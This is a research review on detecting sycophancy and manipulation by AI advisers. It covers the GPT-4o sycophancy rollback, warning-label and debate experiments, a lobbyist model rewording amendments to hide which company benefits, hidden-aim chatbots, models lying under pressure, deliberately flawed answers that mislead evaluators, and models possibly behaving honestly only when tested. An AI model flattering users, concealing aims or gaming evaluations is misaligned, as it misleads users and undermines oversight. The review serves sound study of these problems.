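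Users can check for flattery by posing as someone else. One user wrote as an irrational, hostile character, and ChatGPT accepted what the character said without criticism. Someone in a quarrel could similarly describe it from the other person's side. Naveed and Fain automated this test for 1,591 conflicts, and their baseline model cleared both parties in only a quarter of them. A user who tried it once would therefore probably see no contradiction, even if the model validated users in most of its replies.

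Many people compared ChatGPT's answer with a search engine, a book, an older version or another company's chatbot. Another chatbot is a weaker check than it seems if the user has also told it their opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, and every model, on average, raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. If two chatbots agree with the saver about fund A, they may just be responding to the same hint.

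Users also noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they framed a question differently. One recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general rather than whether bananas had caused an allergic reaction. Reversing the framing is probably the most informative of these checks, because it changes what the user seems to want but not the facts. However, chatbots also contradict themselves at random, so a user would have to ask each version several times. Researchers use the same principle in controlled tests, some of which examine whether a user's wishes change the warnings a model gives.

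The posts cannot show how often users detect sycophancy, because search terms such as "flattery" and "sycophantic" find people who have already noticed something and miss users who believed the praise and so had no reason to complain. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because no one checked whether the conversations that people complained about were sycophantic. The percentages that Noshin and colleagues give are estimates, based on word lists, of how often a theme came up in the discussions, not shares of users.

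People who recognised the flattery did not always reject it. Some knew that ChatGPT was being excessively supportive but valued the support during a crisis or while isolated. Others trained themselves to skip the compliments and read the rest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy in one model update became obvious to the public within days, although the developer's own tests had missed it. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

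The sycophancy was unintended. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

Before its release, the update got generally good results in OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of its behaviour. In a small trial, ratings and usage figures suggested that users liked it. But no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. The trial had the same weakness as the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected, in which people gave higher marks to the model that took their side.

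Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, described the withdrawn version as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

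Users had two advantages that weekend that they normally lack. Regular users could compare the new version with the one they had talked to a few days earlier, and a sudden increase in flattery is easier to notice than constant flattery. Users could also publicly compare the responses they got. Anyone who saw strangers getting the same extravagant praise for very different ideas had good reason to doubt the praise they had received.

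The episode still doesn't show that most users recognised the problem. OpenAI didn't say in either of its accounts how many complaints it received or what made people suspicious. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in a thousand had noticed anything, that would have been half a million people.

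## Experiments with warnings, labels and a second adviser

The regular users who noticed GPT-4o's flattery could compare it with an earlier version, but someone talking to an adviser for the first time can't. Researchers have therefore tried outside help, such as a label, a warning, a running commentary on the adviser's tactics, or a second adviser who argues the other side.

Most experiments with warnings measure whether the adviser's influence shrinks, which doesn't show whether people get better at telling manipulative advice from honest advice. Suppose an adviser on commission moves savers 12 points towards fund A, and an honest adviser moves other savers 12 points towards the fund that is better for them. A warning that cuts both shifts to 6 points halves the first adviser's harm and the second's benefit. A warning that helped savers tell the two advisers apart would reduce the commissioned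 adviser's influence much more than the honest adviser's.

An experiment needs four groups to show this: people with a manipulative adviser and people with an honest one, each with and without the warning. If software triggers the warnings, researchers also have to run it on the honest conversations, because it will flag some of them by mistake. None of the warning experiments below compared all four groups.

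### Naming tactics during the conversation

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. All participants used the same chatbot, 238 through an interface called DISARM and 250 through an ordinary chat window.

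After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, an explanation of how it might be working on them, and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a running summary of the tactics and aims.

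People with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less.

DISARM took its tags from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which named any tactic and aim it would use, so DISARM did not have to detect the manipulation. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to accurate, detailed information about an adviser's aim, which they would rarely have in practice. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was only between 0.01 and 0.11, so the team dropped this approach.

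Adding an honest chatbot would not have been enough to test discernment, because its replies would have had no tags and users could have identified it by that alone. A harder test would use an interface that assigns tags based on the text of the replies and sometimes tags honest ones.

DISARM also changed what people thought of the chatbot. On average, they rated its good intentions 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and their rating of how biased its advice was rose from 4.3 to 5.6. DISARM had a smaller effect on their intention to follow the advice than on their view of the chatbot's ethics and intentions.

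The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages from DISARM's users by how they responded to the chatbot. About 40 per cent showed no resistance. Another 28 per cent disputed the content of the advice, for example by demanding citations or pointing out that it didn't suit the user's situation. In 24 per cent, users tried to change how the chatbot answered, by asking for the other side of the argument, requesting something more specific or refusing a suggestion. About 7 per cent expressed disbelief, unease or anger, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives, even though users could see its hidden aim.

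The 40 per cent figure probably overstates how passive people were once they had been warned. The count averages about eight messages per person, so it must include some that people sent before the first notice. Users who resisted less tended to shift more towards the chatbot's aim, but they may simply have been easier to persuade.

The chatbot's behaviour may partly explain why beliefs shifted less. It had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so if the tags encouraged people to push back, those people would also have faced milder persuasion. The researchers did not sort the other group's messages in the same way, so it isn't clear how much resistance the tags added.

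### Disclosing that an adviser is an AI, or what it is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. The researchers had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot, which they presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

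Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in a second group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Support in that group rose by 6.3 points.

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent correctly said afterwards that they had talked to one, and nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. People had noticed the label, since 98 per cent of the second group recalled it.

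The fuller disclosure made people argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative. The disclosure had told them about the manipulation, so those ratings aren't evidence that they detected it. The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison. The smaller shift may have had a downside, because the chatbot was arguing from evidence about contested policies, and some of its arguments may have been good reasons for people to change their minds.

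The chatbot could not react to the disclosure because the system running it had no information about each participant's group. Human advisers may react. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers exaggerated more after a disclosure. Similarly, a company that had to publish its chatbot's instructions could rewrite them so that the chatbot would persuade people who had already seen them.

A much less specific warning can have a similar effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read that language models can make honest mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Overall, warnings reduced the shift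 in people's beliefs by 48 per cent. In one experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

The warning did not detectably reduce people's trust in generative AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the protection was specific to political persuasion. But people's opinion of AI in general may not predict how they treat a particular chatbot. The same warning might also have halved the influence of a chatbot giving balanced advice. The researchers say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical.

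### Warnings about accurate advice

A warning can also make sound advice less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the view with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' position.

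Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also suggested that the head of OpenAI had ties to that party and showed him with one of its politicians. Others read about a bias that had no political direction and that AI companies try to correct. The rest got no message.

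With no message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. With no message, 34 per cent of people completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 22 per cent after the strongest warning. Warned participants wrote more to ChatGPT than people who got no message, and were more argumentative.

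Democrats read that the data leaned towards Republican sources, and Republicans read that it leaned towards Democratic ones. At least one of these warnings must have been misleading, yet the effects on the two parties did not differ reliably. The warning apparently did not need to be accurate to work, so someone who wanted people to ignore good advice could also use such a warning.

This 28 per cent reduction shows that a warning can weaken accurate advice considerably. The reduction was larger, at 48 per cent, for the manipulative advice in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but the two studies used different warnings, topics and chatbots, so the difference is poor evidence that warnings weaken manipulative advice more than accurate advice.

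### Why some disclosures do little

Other disclosures have had little measurable effect. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels did not reliably reduce choices of promoted books. In another, by Greubel and colleagues, news of a bank's bonus did not make investors detectably warier. The disclosures' wording, their timing and the listener's alternatives could each explain this.

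Wording matters in some cases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label had no detectable effect, but their disclosure that also included the chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's influence. Telling an investor that a bank earns a bonus reveals a motive, but the investor must still work out that the chatbot's description of the funds may be selective. Orchinik and Rand stated that point directly in their warning.

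Yet a warning that clearly describes the problem doesn't always reduce its effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. Neither made people detectably less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair the conflict.

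Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the banners changed people's judgement of the chatbot but not their feeling of being understood, or that people thought the warning applied to others. A simpler possible explanation is that people who discount a flatterer's agreement go back to their own side of the quarrel, which the flatterer was supporting. The warning gives them reason to think their view has less support than it seemed to have, but no reason to prefer another. Discounting a chatbot's political argument is different because people then return to the opinion they held before hearing it. Everyone in the experiment talked to the agreeable chatbot, so the experiment also doesn't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

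There is less evidence on when to warn people. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) tested a browser tool in which a separate language model checks a chatbot's replies for five kinds of manipulative behaviour, including flattery and favouring a brand. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to behave in these ways. Some people got a briefing beforehand and others got warnings as the behaviour occurred. Half of each group also had to write a response to the tool's prompts.

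Without the tool, people followed 71.7 per cent of the slanted recommendations. Plain warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 per cent, and no other version had a reliable effect. When people also had to write a response, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which did not differ reliably from the figure without the tool or with plain warnings. With about thirty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the briefings.

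The warning that worked did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and those who got the plain warnings didn't report greater awareness afterwards. They may have been reacting to the tool's alerts without learning to recognise what triggered them. The measure covered only slanted recommendations, so it doesn't show whether people became warier of the chatbot's ordinary suggestions.

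DISARM also hints that timing matters. Everyone in that experiment learned about the chatbot's hidden aim at the end, but people who had seen the tags during the conversation still rated the advice lower than people who had only just found out. Late timing can't be the main reason other disclosures failed, though, because Orchinik and Rand showed their warning before the conversation and it worked well.

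The listener's alternatives may matter more. When a study measures changes in belief, a suspicious listener can resist the adviser by keeping their original opinion, which takes no knowledge of the subject. Someone choosing between unfamiliar books or funds has to pick something, and if they have only the adviser's descriptions to go on, suspicion alone doesn't tell them what to pick. This explanation fits most of the results, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues' warnings did change choices. To test it properly, researchers would have to vary the alternatives within a single experiment.

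In experiments by Jones and colleagues, listeners relied more on a consistently right adviser than on a consistently wrong one only if they got feedback showing the right answers. In some cases the advice was just a one-line hint naming an answer. A good record did not increase the influence of a full conversation detectably more than it increased the influence of a hint. Listeners may therefore have been learning whether to follow the adviser rather than how to judge its arguments.

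### One adviser or two

A second adviser who argues against the first can give the listener a reason to doubt the first and an alternative. Researchers have tested this mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers call the version with two advisers "debate" and the one with a single adviser "consultancy". In consultancy, the adviser argues for the right answer in about half the cases and the wrong one in the rest, so these experiments can test whether people can tell good advice from bad.

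Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people two-choice questions about science fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The advisers were language models that could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time with no adviser, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent with two advisers arguing for opposite answers.

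The single adviser was right only half the time, so the people who scored 78 per cent must often have recognised when the advice was wrong. They were not typical users, though, because the researchers had trained 30 people and kept the 21 who performed best on measures such as the quality of their explanations.

The researchers read all the cases in which someone chose wrongly. In 74 per cent of those with a single adviser, the main problem was that the person could not get a wrong adviser to reveal the passages that counted against its advice. The adviser had quoted the story accurately but selectively. A person who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed. A saver who asks about the drawbacks of fund A has the same problem.

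A second adviser who argues the other side can quote a passage that the first leaves out. When people still chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the adviser defending the right answer had picked poor quotations. Letting people question the two advisers did not improve accuracy. When language models were the judges, more persuasive advisers lowered the judges' accuracy if the judges heard only one adviser, but raised it if they heard two.

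Later experiments found smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Two opposed advisers raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with one adviser went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

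Rahman and colleagues also report the single-adviser results separately for right and wrong advisers. Combining these figures shows how often people disagreed with each kind of adviser before and after the conversation.

| | Adviser was wrong | Adviser was right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed before the conversation | 61% | 38% |
| Disagreed after the conversation | 37% | 16% |

If disagreeing counts as flagging the adviser, the bottom row gives a hit rate of 37 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent. That is a gap of 21 points, but the gap was already 23 points before the adviser had said anything, because people knew something about the subject. The conversation made them more likely to agree with both kinds of adviser and no better at telling them apart. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an accuracy of 78 per cent corresponds to a gap of 56 points, compared with 20 points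 for people who had no adviser. The verified quotations or the selection of skilled judges may explain much of that difference.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the advisers had no private source to quote from. People judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, and each person took part only once. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after they heard a single adviser.

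The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages imply that the group had only 92 members, so its final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into group votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. They note that in earlier studies where the advisers had no hidden text to draw on, judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone.

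Debate therefore seems to help most when the advisers can produce evidence that the listener can check. Even then, it helps the listener identify the wrong answer but doesn't show which adviser is manipulative, because both argue for the answer they were given and one happens to be right. A saver who listened to one adviser paid commission to sell fund A and another paid commission to sell fund B might well choose the better fund, although both were steering her. But neither adviser would have a reason to mention a third fund that was cheaper than both.

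## Tests that change one condition and compare the advice

A second adviser can help the saver find the better fund, but she still won't know why the first adviser recommended the worse one. One way to find out is to change one thing that doesn't affect which fund is better, such as who pays the adviser, what the saver says she wants, or who is asking, and then ask for advice again. If the recommendation changes, that thing influenced the advice.

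Suppose again that fund B is the better buy, the adviser earns a commission on A, and the saver has said she likes A. Four advisers recommend A, each for a different reason. The invented answers in the table show what each would recommend if one condition changed.

| Reason for recommending A | Commission moves to B | Saver says she prefers B | A colleague asks which fund is better | Adviser rereads the fee table |
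|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A | A | A | B |
| Sincere bias | A | A | A | A |
| Sycophancy | A | B | B | A |
| Hidden aim | B | A | B | A |

The colleague's question shows whether the adviser knows B is better, but not why it told the saver otherwise. Sincere bias is the hardest to confirm, because its only sign is that the answer stays the same in every test, and an untested change might still alter it.

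Answers vary at random, so a researcher testing a language model has to ask many times and compare rates. If a model recommends A in 70 of 100 conversations when the commission is on A, and in 30 of 100 when it is on B, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 10 conversations per condition, the same difference in rates could easily be chance.

The change also must not alter the facts that bear on which advice is best. If fund B raises its fee to pay for the new commission, an honest adviser might change its recommendation too. A saver who says she prefers B because it holds no tobacco shares has also given the adviser a reason to recommend B, beyond the preference itself.

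### Shoppers with different portfolios

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained shoppers posing as clients to human financial advisers and varied the investment portfolios the shoppers presented. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that suited the advisers' financial interests, such as chasing recent returns. Others ran against those interests, such as index funds with very low fees.

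The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

Sycophancy could explain why advisers encouraged clients who were already chasing returns, but not why they talked clients out of cheap index funds, which a flatterer would have praised. Commissions and sincere bias remain as explanations, and the audit can't distinguish them because it varied the clients but not the advisers' pay. Sincere bias is a serious possibility, since Linnainmaa and colleagues found that Canadian advisers invested their own money much as they advised their clients to.

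Comparing advisers who earn commissions with advisers who don't would help only partly, because people who believe in active funds may be more willing to take a job selling them.

### Changing the incentive by a known amount

With a language model, an experimenter can change the incentive and nothing else. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. Each model saw the state, a number between 0 and 1, and sent the listener one message. Its instructions gave it a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12 towards higher numbers. The experiment used the same 200 states at every level of bias.

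Four of the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The others were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Llama broke the format rules so often that the researchers left it out of the combined results.

The table compares the messages the models sent with the most informative messages the theory allows, which get vaguer as the bias grows. The scale runs from 0, where the messages give no information about the number, to 1, where they identify it exactly.

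| Bias | Most ranges the adviser can distinguish | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

With no bias, the models reported the exact number. With a bias, they typically exaggerated by the amount of the bias, so a model given 0.40 and a bias of 0.12 would report about 0.52. At the smallest bias, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of the number plus the bias. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed accurate and honest communication or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

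Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe these messages as close to full revelation because their simulated listener could subtract the bias, having learned from many examples how messages related to the true numbers. A saver who hears one message has no such examples and could not tell from it that the adviser had exaggerated. If she believed the 0.52, she would do exactly what the adviser wanted. The exaggeration becomes obvious only when someone compares messages about the same number at different levels of bias.

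It's less clear that the models meant to mislead. Some may have misread the task and named the action they were supposed to prefer. When the researchers asked separately what each side wanted, the reasoning models answered correctly 91 per cent of the time and the others 65 per cent. Confusion could therefore explain some of the exaggeration, but probably not much of it among the reasoning models.

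Inability to be vague doesn't fully explain why the models stayed precise. When told how many ranges the theory allowed, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 per cent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, while the four older models almost never did. But vagueness would have left the adviser worse off. With a listener who subtracts the bias, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 on average by being precise and 0.050 by being as vague as the theory prescribes. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what these models would do where vagueness benefits the adviser.

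The researchers also nearly published a false result because their preregistered software misread messages that named a range. It scored GPT-5.5 as distinguishing only two ranges, when the model had stated all seven correctly. They found the error by checking the raw messages.

### Wording that hides who benefits

Advice is rarely a number, so the difference between two pieces of advice usually can't be found by subtraction. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025) had a language model act as a corporate lobbyist. It proposed amendments to real US congressional bills to benefit a particular company, and had to word them so that nobody could identify the company.

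An earlier version, *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (2024), gives the fullest account of the results. A second model, the critic, read each amendment along with descriptions of at least four companies that the bill might affect, and ranked the companies by how much they stood to gain. If it ranked the lobbyist's client first, it explained why, and the lobbyist used the explanation to revise the draft up to two times. In the paper's example, the client works on stem cells for heart disease. The critic flags an amendment that directs research money to cardiovascular disease, so the lobbyist rewrites it to favour regenerative medicine, which helps the client just as much.

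When the largest model, Qwen 72B, played both parts, the critic identified the client in 84 per cent of first drafts but only 41 per cent of revised ones. The smallest critics did much worse. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 43 to 23 per cent, and guessing would have scored about 21 per cent, judging by the numbers of bills and companies. The revised drafts still delivered most of the planned benefits.

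Even random rewording would have caused some of that fall by letting a few drafts escape detection. The lobbyist revised only the drafts that the critic had caught, so the identification rate could only go down.

A smaller comparison gives cleaner evidence that the concealment worked. On a tenth of the data, with a mid-sized model, the critic identified the client 62 per cent of the time. When Dogra and colleagues removed the instruction to conceal the benefit, the figure rose to 78 per cent. They also tried changes that shouldn't matter, such as listing the companies in reverse order, and these moved the figure by no more than about four points, much less than the 16-point rise from removing the instruction.

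The critic had an easier task than a real legislator, because every amendment had a hidden client and the critic only had to name the company that gained most. An honest amendment to fund stem-cell research would also help some company more than others, and the critic would have named that company too, so the experiment doesn't measure the critic's false-alarm rate.

The critic also judged each draft on its own. An auditor who controlled the lobbyist could give it the same bill with a different client and see which phrases changed. Wording that looks neutral in one draft looks much less neutral if it changes with the client. Without that comparison, software generally has trouble detecting subtle persuasion. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) reports that automatic detectors can spot a model's overt persuasion more easily than a person's, but consistently do worse when the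 model is subtle.

### Changing what the listener wants

Researchers test for sycophancy by changing what the listener says they want instead of the adviser's incentive. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) did this with seven leading models and twelve investments, ranging from ordinary index funds to outright frauds. The user asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations, and in the other half described the same investments but was already enthusiastic about them.

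Enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings about the frauds, although Powdthavee had predicted it would. On a scale from 0 to 5, the warnings averaged 4.57 for neutral users and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones. The models gave almost no warnings about the legitimate funds, so they weren't simply warning users about every investment.

Some warnings weakened later in the conversation. All users pressed the model in their second message, for instance by saying they had done their research or that other people were investing. GPT-4o mini's warnings then weakened by 2.33 points on average, Llama's by 0.79 and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's grew slightly stronger. Models almost never endorsed a fraud they had warned about.

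Every user applied pressure at that stage, so there was no comparison group without it. A model that has just given a long warning may not repeat it, whatever the user says. The reason for the drop matters little to a user who acts on the latest reply, but the drop is weaker evidence of sycophancy than a difference between enthusiastic and neutral users would have been.

In the same study, 1,201 people also played the adviser. They endorsed frauds 13.3 per cent of the time for neutral clients and 14.1 per cent for enthusiastic ones, while the models never did so in their first replies. These people had no stake in the investments, and the client's enthusiasm made no detectable difference, so honest error is the most natural explanation for their endorsing frauds. But the models were also more cautious about the legitimate funds, which they endorsed only 44 per cent of the time, compared with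 78 per cent for people.

Gemini matched the other models on the clearest frauds but gave much milder warnings about the medium-risk investments, averaging 1.93 compared with Claude's 3.60. Powdthavee attributes this to poor calibration rather than accommodating the user, because the warnings were milder even before any pressure.

These results seem to conflict with those of Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that every model they tested slanted its points towards the user's leaning. The difference may come from the questions asked. Some of Powdthavee's frauds promised mathematically impossible returns, and developers train models to put avoiding harm ahead of pleasing the user. Fund A is legal but expensive, so a model that does not flatter the victim of a fraud might still flatter the saver.

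### Comparing recommendations with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) presents a test that first pressures a model to say something false, then asks about the same point three times without the pressure. A second model works out what each answer asserts. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the model's answers without pressure, it counts as a lie. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout counts as inaccurate but honest.

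This separates lies from honest errors, which a fact-checker cannot do. Many of the leading models of the time lied on some of the examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the same benchmark as having over 1,500 examples and six kinds of pressure. In one kind, the model receives private facts along with encouragement to tell the user a different story, much like the hidden instruction to sell fund A. In another, the user asks the model to write disinformation. A model that complies writes a falsehood but doesn't deceive the user, so the overall share of lies doesn't measure how often models mislead their users.

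Greubel and colleagues ran a simple version of this check when they confirmed that the model behind their fund-selling chatbot could identify the better fund. Like fact-checking, it would not catch a pitch that misleads only by omission.

A gap between what a model believes and what it recommends is not necessarily a sign of a hidden aim, as an experiment by the finance researcher Xingjian Zheng (2026) shows. Eight of OpenAI's GPT models chose between a safe bond and a risky stock, and separately estimated the probability that the stock was a good one, which they could work out from the dividends it had paid. Before each choice, they saw a picture unrelated to the investment and wrote down what it brought to mind.

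Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, according to *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*. The models' probability estimates barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. In one example, a model estimated an 80 per cent chance that the stock was good but chose the bond after seeing an unpleasant picture.

A test that compared beliefs with recommendations would have flagged these models, even though no commission was attached to the pictures and nobody had told the models which asset to favour. Zheng traces the effect to the mood of what the model recalled. When a picture was cheerful but the model's associations were gloomy, the choice matched the associations. By the study's estimates, the effect was about an eighth as large in the newer GPT-5.4 models as in the older ones.

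Other irrelevant details can make advice look like salesmanship. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium version of a product 36 per cent more often when the money came from a gift card than when it came from a checking account. A shopper who noticed this might reasonably suspect that someone was earning a commission. Models can also have steadier leanings. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) finds that larger models' investment decisions depend more strongly on certain human-like preferences that break the standard rules of rational choice. This looks more like sincere bias than salesmanship, and it suggests that making models larger won't necessarily remove it.

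A gap between belief and recommendation is better evidence of strategy if it changes with the adviser's interest. In the fund case, a researcher could move the commission from A to B and see whether the gap reverses. But the word "commission" might bias the model towards whichever fund it appears next to, as the pictures did. As a control, the researcher could tell the model that another firm's advisers earn the commission. If the model favours A in both cases, it is probably reacting to the mention of A. If it favours A only when it stands to gain, association is a much less likely explanation.

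### When a test finds nothing

Finding no shift in the advice is weaker evidence than finding one, because a model with a hidden aim might recognise that it is being tested and give honest advice until the test is over. Even a fresh copy that sees only one version of the question might recognise the test, because test questions often look artificial. The experiments on cheap talk and fraud cannot rule this out, since an abstract game with payoff formulas and a fund with impossible returns are both easy to recognise as exercises.

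Models sometimes mislead evaluators for other reasons. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle, deliberate errors. An evaluator who judged these answers by how they sounded would overestimate how dangerous the model was. More capable models were better at producing such answers. The finding shows that models' answers can be a poor guide to what they would really do, but it doesn't show that the models detected that they were being tested.

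The test also has to vary the condition that influences the advice. An adviser who waits until a large sum is at stake before misleading a client will pass any number of tests with small sums, and an auditor who doesn't know about a sponsorship deal won't think to test its effect.

The saver can do much less. She can state the opposite preference in a new conversation, as some ChatGPT users did to check for flattery. However, a chatbot that remembers earlier chats may not start afresh, and a human adviser certainly won't. She also cannot move a commission that she doesn't know about. Only someone who can change the adviser's instructions can do that, such as the operator or an auditor with the operator's cooperation.

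Even then, the auditor learns only how the adviser tends to behave. If a model recommends A 70 times in 100 when the commission is on A, and 30 times when it is on B, moving the commission would have changed at least 40 of the 70 recommendations of A, but nobody could tell a particular saver whether hers was one of them.

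## Experiments with models as detectors

Researchers have tested language models both as judges of someone else's conversation and as recipients of advice. In the first role, a model might read a saver's conversation with an adviser and judge whether the adviser steered her. In the second, a model might choose a fund for her and have to decide how far to believe the sales pitches it reads.

Researchers can check a judge's verdict on an adviser against what they know about that adviser. A listener makes a choice instead of giving a verdict, and it may choose well without forming any view of the adviser, for example by working out which fund is cheaper.

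### Ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues tested judges on ten categories of behaviour that they call hidden intentions. These are strategic vagueness, false claims to authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe code, covert advertising, political slant, mirroring of the user's views, emotional pressure and disinformation.

Srivastav and colleagues accept that some of the ten behaviours can arise without anyone planning them. A model may hedge because it is unsure, or agree with users because its training rewarded agreement. The categories therefore cover sycophancy and sincere bias as well as manipulation, and a judge could recognise all ten without being able to tell which of the three it was seeing.

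To get test cases with known answers, the researchers instructed two small models to misbehave on one topic and answer normally otherwise. For covert advertising, the model promoted Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars or, in a second version, Lenovo whenever someone asked about laptops. Each category had 400 replies, half with the planted behaviour. Three people, including two of the paper's authors, checked a tenth of the replies without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 87.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the category.

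Each judge read a question and a reply. Some judges were told which category to look for, some got descriptions of all ten, and some got only a general description of manipulation. The table shows the results for three of OpenAI's models.

| Judge | What it was told | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The category | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten categories | 91% | 29% |
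| GPT-4.1 | No categories | 80% | 19% |
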